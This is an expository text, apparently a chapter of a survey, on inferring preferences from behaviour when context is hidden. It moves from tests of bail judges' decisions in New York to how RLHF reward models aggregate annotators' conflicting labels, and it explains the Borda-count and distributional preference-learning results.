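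Everyone in the box-moving task wanted the boxes on the truck, and the order in which they fetched them might depend on where the robot was standing. Someone who fetched the red box first therefore didn't necessarily like red boxes. A robot that treated the order as a lasting preference would keep leaving the red box for that person, even when another was closer.

The same problem affects any machine that acts on inferred preferences. In the junction example, a single reward fitted to the log would make left and right equally good, so the machine would conclude that the mice didn't care which way they went, even though they cared on every visit in all three explanations. If $z$ is the state of the port, the machine should keep the port full. If $z$ is thirst, the machine should offer water when the mouse needs it. If there are two kinds of mice, the machine should treat each kind differently,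 and if it must choose one option for all of them, someone has to decide whose preferences count for more.

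## Bail judges who know more than the case file

An analyst who is free to assume unlimited hidden context can make any behaviour look optimal. Suppose a doctor picks treatments by tossing a coin. If the hidden variable $z$ is the treatment the coin selected, and the reward is 1 for giving treatment $z$ and 0 otherwise, the doctor earns the highest possible reward with every patient. Minimum-perturbation IRL penalises such explanations but never rejects one. The claim that a demonstrator had unrecorded reasons means very little if no evidence could count against it.

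Economists have the same problem. Deb and Renou (2021) point out that if people can receive private signals of any kind, any set of choices is consistent with choosing well, even if everyone wants the same thing.

Data on what happened after each decision can partly solve this problem. If a judge chose which defendants to release before trial by flipping a coin, those released would be no more likely to turn up in court than the others. Economists have used this to test bail judges, who learn things in the courtroom that the case file omits.

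### What would the detained defendants have done?

After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Judges can also set a bail amount, but researchers usually treat the decision as a choice between release and detention. Judges in the city are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court, so their aims should be simpler than a doctor's.

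*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares judges' decisions with those of an algorithm that predicts what defendants will do. The New York data cover arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, including 758,027 cases that required a release decision. In one simulation, the algorithm could either reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

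Such a comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. The algorithm can estimate this from released defendants with similar files, but the judge may have detained someone because of alarming behaviour in the courtroom. The detained defendants could then be much riskier than their files suggest, and an algorithm that released them would do worse than predicted.

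New York assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, and lawyers have little influence over which judge hears a case. Within the same courtroom, shift, weekday and month, strict and lenient judges therefore get similar defendants. If lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, the algorithm can start with the lenient judges' 90 and choose ten more to detain. The analyst knows the outcomes of the remaining 80, because the lenient judges released them all, and can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judges' 80 without guessing any.

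A judge who sees everything in the file and more should do at least as well as an algorithm that has only the file, provided both have the same objective. The result therefore suggests that judges use their information badly, but they might also have other aims, such as preventing mostly violent crime or reducing racial inequality. Kleinberg and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

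That doesn't cover every aim a judge might have, and combining many judges creates a further problem. Suppose one judge releases everyone whose risk of missing a court date is below 50%, and another releases only those below 10%. In the combined data, a defendant with a 40% risk may go free while one with a 20% risk stays in jail. Each judge is consistent, and they disagree only about how bad it is to miss a court date, but their combined decisions look like a mistake.

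### A test that allows any private information

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, avoids this problem by testing each judge separately. The test places no limits on what the judge might have learned in the courtroom.

Let $x$ be the recorded facts of a case, $v$ everything else the judge knew, and $Y$ whether the defendant would miss court if released. The utility $u(a,Y)$, which plays the part of the reward, measures how good action $a$ is in the judge's eyes given $Y$. A judge who chooses well takes action $a$ instead of $a'$ only if

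$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,Y)-u(a',Y)\mid x,v\big]\ge 0.$$

The analyst can't check this condition, because nobody recorded $v$. But if it holds for every $v$ that led the judge to choose $a$, it must also hold on average over those cases:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,Y)-u(a',Y)\mid a,x\big]\ge 0.$$

The formula no longer contains the judge's private information. Whatever the judge knew, each action must have been at least as good as any alternative, on average, across the cases where the judge chose it.

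Rambachan also proves the converse in a 2022 version of the paper. If some utility satisfies the inequality for every action and every kind of case, then some private information would lead a competent judge to make exactly the recorded decisions. Suppose an adviser tells the judge "release" or "detain" before each decision, always matching what the judge actually did. If the inequality holds, a judge who knows only the file and the advice does best to follow the advice. The hidden variable may therefore name the action, but only if following it is the judge's best choice.

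Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to jailing someone who would have turned up, and a loss of $k$ to releasing someone who misses court. In one group of defendants, 40% of those the judge released missed court. In another group, at most 20% of those the judge detained would have missed it. Releasing people from the first group makes sense only if $0.4k\le 0.6$, so $k$ can be at most 1.5. Detaining people from the second makes sense only if $0.2k\ge 0.8$, so $k$ must be at least 4. No value of $k$ meets both conditions, so private information cannot justify both sets of decisions if the judge uses the same $k$ for both groups.

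The judge could have done better by detaining 100 of the released defendants, chosen at random, and releasing 100 of the detained ones. At least 20 fewer people would have missed court, and the judge would have jailed at least 20 fewer people who would have turned up. The judge could have done this without knowing anything about the individual defendants.

A judge who decides by tossing a coin also fails the test, as long as the groups differ in risk. The coin doesn't predict who will turn up, so if 10% of one group and 40% of another would miss court, the judge will release people who miss court 40% of the time and detain people who would miss it only 10% of the time.

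For a judge who passes, the test gives a range of possible preferences. Write $p_g$ for the share of released defendants in group $g$ who missed court and $q_g$ for the share of detained ones who would have. The decisions are consistent with choosing well exactly when some $k$ satisfies

$$\max_g p_g\;\le\;\frac{1}{1+k}\;\le\;\min_g q_g.$$

If the highest $p_g$ is 10% and the lowest $q_g$ is 25%, the judge considers a missed court date between 3 and 9 times as bad as an unnecessary detention. Ordinary IRL would give a single number, but only by assuming something about what the judge knew.

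### Limits from more lenient judges

The test requires $q_g$, which nobody observes. Random assignment can put an upper bound on it, which is enough to show that a judge made a mistake.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and four of the 90 miss court. Even if all ten people they detained would have missed court too, at most 14 in 100 would miss court if everyone were released. Another judge, who gets similar defendants, releases only 50 of every 100, and four of those miss court. So at most ten of the 50 people this judge detained would have missed court, which is the 20% in the example above. Without the lenient judges, the analyst couldn't rule out that all 50 would have.

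This argument allows judges to differ in their aims and in how much they learn from the courtroom. It doesn't require a strict judge to detain everyone a lenient judge would. It works best when some judges release almost everybody, because each defendant whom even the lenient judges detain loosens the limit.

### What the New York test found

Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases. Together they heard 243,118 cases, at least 5,000 each, and released 73.6% of the defendants. The data include each defendant's race, age and gender, the current charges, the criminal record and any earlier failures to appear in court.

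Even this many cases are too few to compare every kind of defendant. Reducing each recorded trait to a yes-or-no value still gives 134,062 combinations, with about four cases in each. Rambachan therefore trained a model on the defendants released by other judges to predict who would miss court, and sorted each judge's defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The test is whether released defendants from the riskier bands missed court more often than detained defendants from the safer bands possibly could have if released.

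The test is fair even if the model isn't very accurate, because a judge who chooses well in every kind of case also satisfies the inequality when the analyst combines those cases into bands. Poor bands only make the judge's mistakes harder to detect.

The result depends on which traits may affect the judge's aims. For example, a judge might be more reluctant to jail a young defendant than an older one with the same risk. The table shows the share of judges who failed under four assumptions.

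| Traits that may affect the judge's aims | Failed at the 5% level | Failed after correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because testing 25 judges at the 5% level would produce about one failure by chance even if all of them chose well. Rambachan concludes that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting who will miss court. The true share could be higher, because the wide limits and coarse bands may hide smaller mistakes by the other judges.

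In the table, the share of failures is highest when both race and the type of charge may matter, even though allowing a judge more possible aims can only make the decisions easier to excuse. This is probably because Rambachan drew the risk bands separately within each combination of traits, so the rows don't test the same comparisons.

For every judge who failed, the largest error involved defendants in the two safest or the two riskiest bands. Where the data were informative, they showed that judges reacted too little to differences in risk. Suppose the true chances of missing court are 80% for one defendant and 20% for another, but a judge acts as if they were 67% and 33%. The true odds differ by a factor of 16 and the judge's by a factor of 4, so the judge ranks the defendants correctly but treats them as much more alike than they are.

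Rambachan also calculates how far a judge's decisions must be from optimal, whatever the judge knew. The method gives each group an allowance for error and makes the allowances as small as the data permit. In the 40% and 20% example, the two groups' allowances must add up to at least 0.2, on a scale where the losses from a missed court date and an unnecessary detention add up to 1. Rambachan looks for the least error while allowing any amount of missing context, whereas Benac and colleagues assume good decisions and look for the least missing context that could explain them.

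### Should an algorithm take over?

Rambachan's simulations support a narrower role for algorithms than the full replacement of judges that Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations might suggest. For judges who failed the test, letting an algorithm decide only the safest and riskiest cases was never worse than the judges' own decisions, and it was up to 20% better under some weightings of the harms involved. Replacing the same judges in all cases could be up to 25% worse. Replacing judges who passed the test could also do harm.

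This may be because judges know something useful about the defendants in the middle, where the file is least decisive. However, these percentages compare the worst results that the data allow. The algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and how they would behave is partly unknown. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from pessimistic assumptions about them rather than from the judge's knowledge.

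### The price of the test

The test requires outcome data, a way to limit what the missing outcomes could have been, and a restriction on the judge's aims. Rambachan proves that without that limit every judge passes, because the analyst can always suppose that all the detained defendants would have missed court and that the judge knew it.

Random assignment is one way to get such a limit, but assignment in New York wasn't perfectly random. Rambachan found small relationships between defendants' recorded traits and their judge's leniency, but a joint test rejected random assignment for young Black defendants. This matters because most of the largest errors involved Black defendants. The analyst can instead assume that detained defendants would miss court at no more than some multiple of the rate for released ones. Rambachan got similar results that way, but the analyst has to choose the multiple.

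*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) shows how little can be learned from outcomes when they are observed only for the chosen action. In its setup, a decision-maker, such as a government, chooses the actions, and an adviser, such as the opposition, recommends different ones. If both simply choose the best action given what they know, no amount of such data can show whether following the adviser would have produced better results. The New York test avoids this problem because other judges released similar defendants.

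The restriction on aims is harder to defend because no dataset can confirm it. If every recorded trait may affect the judge's aims, the 40% and 20% example no longer shows a mistake, because the judge may consider missed court dates less serious in one group than in the other. The inequality then applies only within each group, where it requires detained defendants to be at least as risky as released ones. Under the usual limits, a judge can nearly always meet this requirement, so the test can detect almost no mistakes.

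The test also requires that unrecorded facts affect only the judge's prediction of who will miss court, not the judge's aims. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, give family circumstances as an example of a fact that could break this rule. Suppose a defendant looks after small children alone. The judge may be reluctant to jail this person, and the childcare may also make it harder for them to get to court. The judge could then release the defendant out of mercy, knowing the risk was high, and the test would count the decision as a prediction mistake.

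For this reason, Rambachan and Ludwig say that a failed test is evidence against the combination of two assumptions: that the judge predicts accurately, and that only the listed traits affect the judge's aims. They vary the list to see how much the result depends on it, but every list contains only recorded traits. They also caution that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the findings may not apply to judges there today.

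The restriction on unrecorded facts also answers the coin-toss objection. In the doctor's case, the hidden variable entered the reward directly, so the analyst could choose a reward to suit any decision. In the bail test, hidden facts can affect the reward only through whether the defendant turns up, which is observable.

Most IRL datasets lack at least one of the three requirements. The two-treatment hospital recorded no outcomes. The highway footage recorded outcomes, but drivers were not randomly assigned to traffic. Intensive-care records include deaths, but the test could settle the dispute over those doctors only if chance largely determined which doctor treated each patient.

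Medicine also poses a problem that bail does not, because a patient has a possible outcome under every treatment. In bail, only people the judge releases can miss court, so the analyst has just one unknown outcome to bound. Rambachan's inequality still applies in medicine, but to test a doctor who gave treatment A, the analyst has to know something about how the same patients would have done on treatment B.

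### Learning about preferences without outcomes

Other restrictions can replace outcome data. In *Identification and Inference in Discrete Choice Models with Imperfect Information*, Gualdani and Sinha (2020) study how much an analyst can infer about preferences from choices alone when people's information is unknown. They assume a form for the utility and a shared family of prior beliefs, but allow each person to have learned nothing, the whole truth, or anything in between.

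The method tests each candidate utility by imagining an all-knowing mediator who recommends an option to every person. The candidate survives if some set of recommendations would be worth following under that utility and would produce the choices in the data. A computer can check this with linear programming. The result is a set of possible preferences instead of a single estimate.

Gualdani and Sinha applied the method to the 2017 general election in the UK. They assumed that voters knew how close each party was to their own views on a few prominent issues, but might be uncertain about the candidates' qualities and more technical policies. Some conclusions about voters' preferences seemed clear under the assumption that voters knew everything about these matters, or that they knew nothing, but several were no longer clear without either assumption. A researcher using an ordinary analysis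 would have reported those conclusions as facts about preferences, although they came partly from an assumption about what voters knew.

Deb and Renou instead assume that several people share the same information, even if the analyst never sees it. Suppose two employers read the same applications and each invites anyone whose chance of being a good worker is above some threshold. The employer with the lower threshold must invite everyone the other one invites. If the first employer invites only Ann and the second invites only Beth, no pair of thresholds can explain their decisions. The analyst can therefore reject the model using two employers' decisions about two applicants, without data on how either applicant would have performed.

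In one of their examples, the employers disagree in this way about a man and a woman, but their decisions are consistent among the men and among the women. Different thresholds for men and women would explain this pattern, so it is suggestive evidence of discrimination. That conclusion depends on the employers having the same information. If each may have private information of any kind, one employer may have heard something good about Ann and the other something good about Beth, in which case their decisions would not contradict each other.

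## Preference labels for language models

The doctors, drivers and judges in earlier sections were doing their own jobs, and analysts studied the records afterwards. Developers of language models more often pay people to make judgements. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible answers, then picks the better one. The developers fit a reward model to many such labels so that it can score answers nobody has judged. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

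The usual reward model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, assumes that the probability of preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the soft-optimal rule with two options and a temperature of 1. As before, fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

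A typical preference dataset has the prompt, the two answers and the label. It leaves out who the annotator was, what they thought the answer was for, and often which instructions they followed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. RLHF then teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. The change is slightly more convenient for most students but very bad for those who need the money.

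### A voting rule inside the training loss

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree for reasons that aren't recorded in the data, a reward model learns to rank answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another answer.

To see why, let $p(a,c)$ be the share of labels that prefer $a$ to $c$. At the best fit, a small change to any reward no longer improves the loss, which means that for every answer $a$

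$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The left side is the total of $a$'s predicted win rates, and the right side is the total of its actual win rates. Adding one half to both sides, as if $a$ also tied with itself, turns the left side into $f(r(a))$, where $f(t)=\sum_c\sigma(t-r(c))$ is the same increasing function for every answer. An answer with a higher total of actual win rates therefore has a higher reward.

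The theorem assumes unlimited labels, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. It also requires a finite best fit, which a small penalty on large rewards guarantees.

Suppose there are three answers and two kinds of annotator, who always choose the answer with the higher utility.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility in 60% of labels | 10 | 1 | 0 |
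| Utility in 40% of labels | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean utility | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum of win rates | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Fitted reward, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B and A's mean utility is six times B's. The fitted rewards imply that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B ranks first because everyone prefers it to C, while 40% of annotators put A last.

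Siththaranjan and colleagues use a similar example to show that Borda count can rank answers differently from mean utility even when the majority agrees with mean utility on every pair. They also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile rank among the answers. A utility of 10 therefore counts no more than a utility of 1.1, as long as the order stays the same. This hurts the students who need a Pell Grant, but it stops a few people with extreme preferences from determining the result.

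The result also depends on which answers the developers include, which has little to do with what people want. If they leave out C, A comes first. If they keep C and add three paraphrases of A, which annotators like as much as the original, A's total is 2.7 and B's is 2.6, so A again comes first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often generate many versions of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

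Developers often replace several annotators' labels for a pair with the majority label before training. This changes the voting rule, because the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win, so A comes first with two wins.

Annotators can also manipulate the result. If the 60% who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and A would win.

### When the ranking matches average utility

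Borda count agrees with mean utility in one important case. Suppose each answer's utility is its mean plus a random deviation, drawn independently from the same distribution for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward then ranks answers by mean utility, provided small differences between deviations are possible. The assumption that deviations are independent and share a distribution resembles the econometricians' assumption about unobserved shocks. The worked example violates it because A's utility varies much more than B's.

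No other way of processing the labels can guarantee the right ranking, because the labels show how often people prefer an answer but not how much is at stake. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can cost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user makes one comparison, following a Bradley–Terry model of their own with sensitivity $\beta$. For any training method, there is a population in which the best possible average utility exceeds what the method achieves by a factor of at least

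$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At a sensitivity of 5, where users choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, the factor is about 2.5. Standard RLHF can do worse than this bound. Nash learning from human feedback roughly achieves it by searching for a policy whose answers do well in head-to-head comparisons with those of any other policy. In the worked example, it would choose A.

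### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of hidden context. Annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. A reward model trained on both kinds of comparison receives no information about which standard applied to each label.

Hiding the purpose of each label caused little trouble at first, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to get a harmful answer, and the reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment shows what happens when the reward model cannot infer a label's purpose from the prompt.

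They then tested the reward models on 187 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each came with one safe and one harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and how often its scores matched annotators' judgments of which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
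|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicting a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, scored cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest because they come from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers also tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot with them.

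The last two rows show the proposed remedy, distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the model predicts a range of possible utilities for each answer. The version in the table spreads probability over ten possible values. A simpler version predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and fits them to the labels with

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

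where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ suggests that hidden context affects how people judge that answer. The cautious score is the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution, so it penalises answers that some annotators might strongly dislike.

Predicting a distribution helped only when the researchers used the cautious score. Until then, harmful answers did better than under the ordinary reward model. The cautious score roughly halved the ordinary model's error rate on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points.

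For a whole dataset, the researchers measured the share of the variation in utility that the answers explain. In the simpler version, this share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but fell to 0.53 when the two were mixed. The ten-value version, however, also gave 0.53 for harmlessness labels alone. Researchers can therefore use the measure to compare datasets under one method, but no fixed value shows that context is missing.

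### What the spread can and cannot show

In the worked example, the simpler version can fit the labels almost exactly by giving A a mean of 26 and a standard deviation of 100. B has a mean of 1 and C a mean of 0, both with hardly any spread. The large spread correctly marks A as the answer people disagree about. A ranks first by mean and last by cautious score, so the developers still have to choose between the two rankings.

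Caution is sensible if A is instructions for making a bomb, but not if it is information about the Pell Grant. Both answers would have a wide spread, so a cautious chatbot would avoid both.

The means and standard deviations also have no natural scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that multiplying them all by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged. This doesn't affect the ranking of answers or the share of explained variation, but it makes comparing raw standard deviations from two separately trained models meaningless.

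Their solution is to also ask whether each answer is above a low standard and whether it is above a high one. If the standards are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements put the answer above the first and 50% above the second, its mean and standard deviation must both be about 1. In their experiments, however, other reward models and language models supplied these judgements, so the resulting spread may reflect those models more than disagreement between people.

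### Reward models that use context

Another approach is to learn several rewards. *MiCRo*, by Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), models the labels as

$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k(x,y')\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $w_k(x)$ is the weight of reward $k$ for that prompt. This is similar to the model of mice with hidden intentions, except that the prompt sets the weights. A question about code might give more weight to accuracy, and a request for a poem might give more to style.

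Two people who type the same prompt still get the same weights, so Shen and colleagues add a second stage that also uses context such as the user's instructions or history. This stage gives more weight to rewards that predict the new labels well. Suppose two rewards start with equal weights, and one assigns the chosen answer a probability of 90% while the other assigns it 30%. At a temperature of 1, the update is Bayes' rule, and the new target weights are 75% and 25%.

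It's unclear how well this works for new users. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, a 2026 paper on a rival method, adapted several reward models to five simulated users with 50 examples each. Adaptation improved the rival method but made MiCRo less accurate.

Most people won't label even 50 pairs of answers, so researchers look for ways to learn from fewer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of basic rewards from many people and represents each new person by a short list of weights. *PerSPL* (2026) adds unlabelled answers and predicts how the user would have judged them. Both methods rely on what the model has learned from other people, so they should work best for users who resemble those people.

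The simplest method is to put a user's past choices in the reward model's prompt. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models learn the user's preferences from these examples. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, so the examples described someone with the opposite tastes. After the swap, 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

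The examples had raised accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%, so the models were using them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models rely on other clues, such as what the user had asked about. Their alternative method makes a small temporary change to the model's weights for each past choice, and swapping the labels reverses the change. The method was up to 5.85 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones.

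Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that a transformer can't adapt correctly to some new people from binary labels alone, even with unlimited examples, but they prove this only for a very simple single-layer transformer. Gölz and colleagues note that with enough comparisons from one person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary fitting recovers that person's utilities up to a constant. The obstacle is therefore the simple transformer rather than the labels.

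Sun and colleagues propose recording how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. These times would give some evidence about the stakes, which ordinary labels don't, although people may also decide quickly because the answers are short or they are bored.

### When pooled labels still rank safely

Pooling labels isn't always harmful. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that if every group of annotators prefers every safe behaviour to every unsafe one, the pooled reward is also higher for every safe behaviour than for any unsafe one. This follows from the Borda result. If everyone prefers B to C, then B beats everything that C beats and also beats C, so B's average win rate must be higher.

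The guarantee requires agreement under every standard that annotators apply, including standards unrelated to safety. The jailbreak experiment doesn't contradict it, because the labels for helpfulness often favoured the harmful answer.

Learning to rank answers correctly from preference labels also requires a sufficiently flexible reward model. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. This can happen because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons, which may affect the total loss more.

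Even if the pooled reward is safe, one group may dominate the rest of the ranking. Lin and Brown prove that once a group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the pooled ranking is exactly that group's ranking. In the worked example, the threshold is two thirds. At 60%, the larger group has to accept B, but at 67% the pooled ranking is A, B, C, the order that group prefers. In a simulated running task where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still favoured safe runs but overvalued the speed that the largest group preferred.

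### How comparisons differ from demonstrations

A comparison is in some ways easier to interpret than a demonstration. The annotator makes a single choice between two visible options, so the analyst doesn't need to model planning, discounting or the effects of actions. Developers also run the data collection, so they can easily store an annotator's instructions and an anonymous identifier with each label, whereas a hospital can't go back and record what a doctor heard years ago.

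An identifier is useful even if nothing else is known about the annotator. If half the labels favour short answers, perhaps nobody cares about length, or half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones. One label per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart. With two labels per person, the second choice tends to match the first only if people have preferences about length. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some further conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the different types of people and how common they are.

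Comparisons can also show that no single reward fits. In the two-treatment example, the soft-optimal rule reproduced the doctors' frequencies exactly, so the fit could not reveal a problem. With three answers, the comparisons constrain each other. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example where two thirds of labels prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. No reward can reproduce this cycle, even though every annotator may be consistent. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and so predicts that each answer in a pair is equally likely to be preferred.

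They also show that a more detailed representation of the answers can expose more such cycles, because it separates answers that a cruder model treats as identical. A larger reward model may therefore fit some distinctions better but also expose more disagreements that no score can represent.

As with the mice, a hidden difference in circumstances can produce exactly the same labels as a difference in tastes. An annotator's mistakes are also harder to prove than a bail judge's, because there is often no later event, like a missed court date, to check the label against.

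### Disagreement that more context would not remove

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, different interpretations and values as sources of disagreement between annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels reflect no preference, because the annotator had to pick something. These causes need different remedies, but a dataset of pooled labels doesn't separate them.

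One test of why people disagree about a chatbot's response is to give them the same information and see whether they still disagree. If two people disagree about whether a chatbot should state the maximum safe dose of a drug, but agree once they learn that the user is a nurse, the prompt lacked context. If people with the same information still disagree about whether the chatbot should argue for assisted dying, knowing more about the user may not help, because they want different things from the chatbot.

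Recording who made each judgement would then make the labels easier to predict, but it wouldn't settle the disagreement. A separate reward for each user works well for questions of style, where one person's answer needn't affect anyone else, but less well for a request that could harm a third party, who may never have labelled anything. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the related point that methods designed for diverse preferences don't by themselves solve the problem of combining them.

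Developers who need one policy for everyone therefore have to choose a rule for combining labels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that pooling labels doesn't recover a neutral "human preference". In the worked example, majority voting favours A, while Borda count and the cautious score favour B. Even a complete and accurate record of every annotator's reasons wouldn't show which rule is fair.
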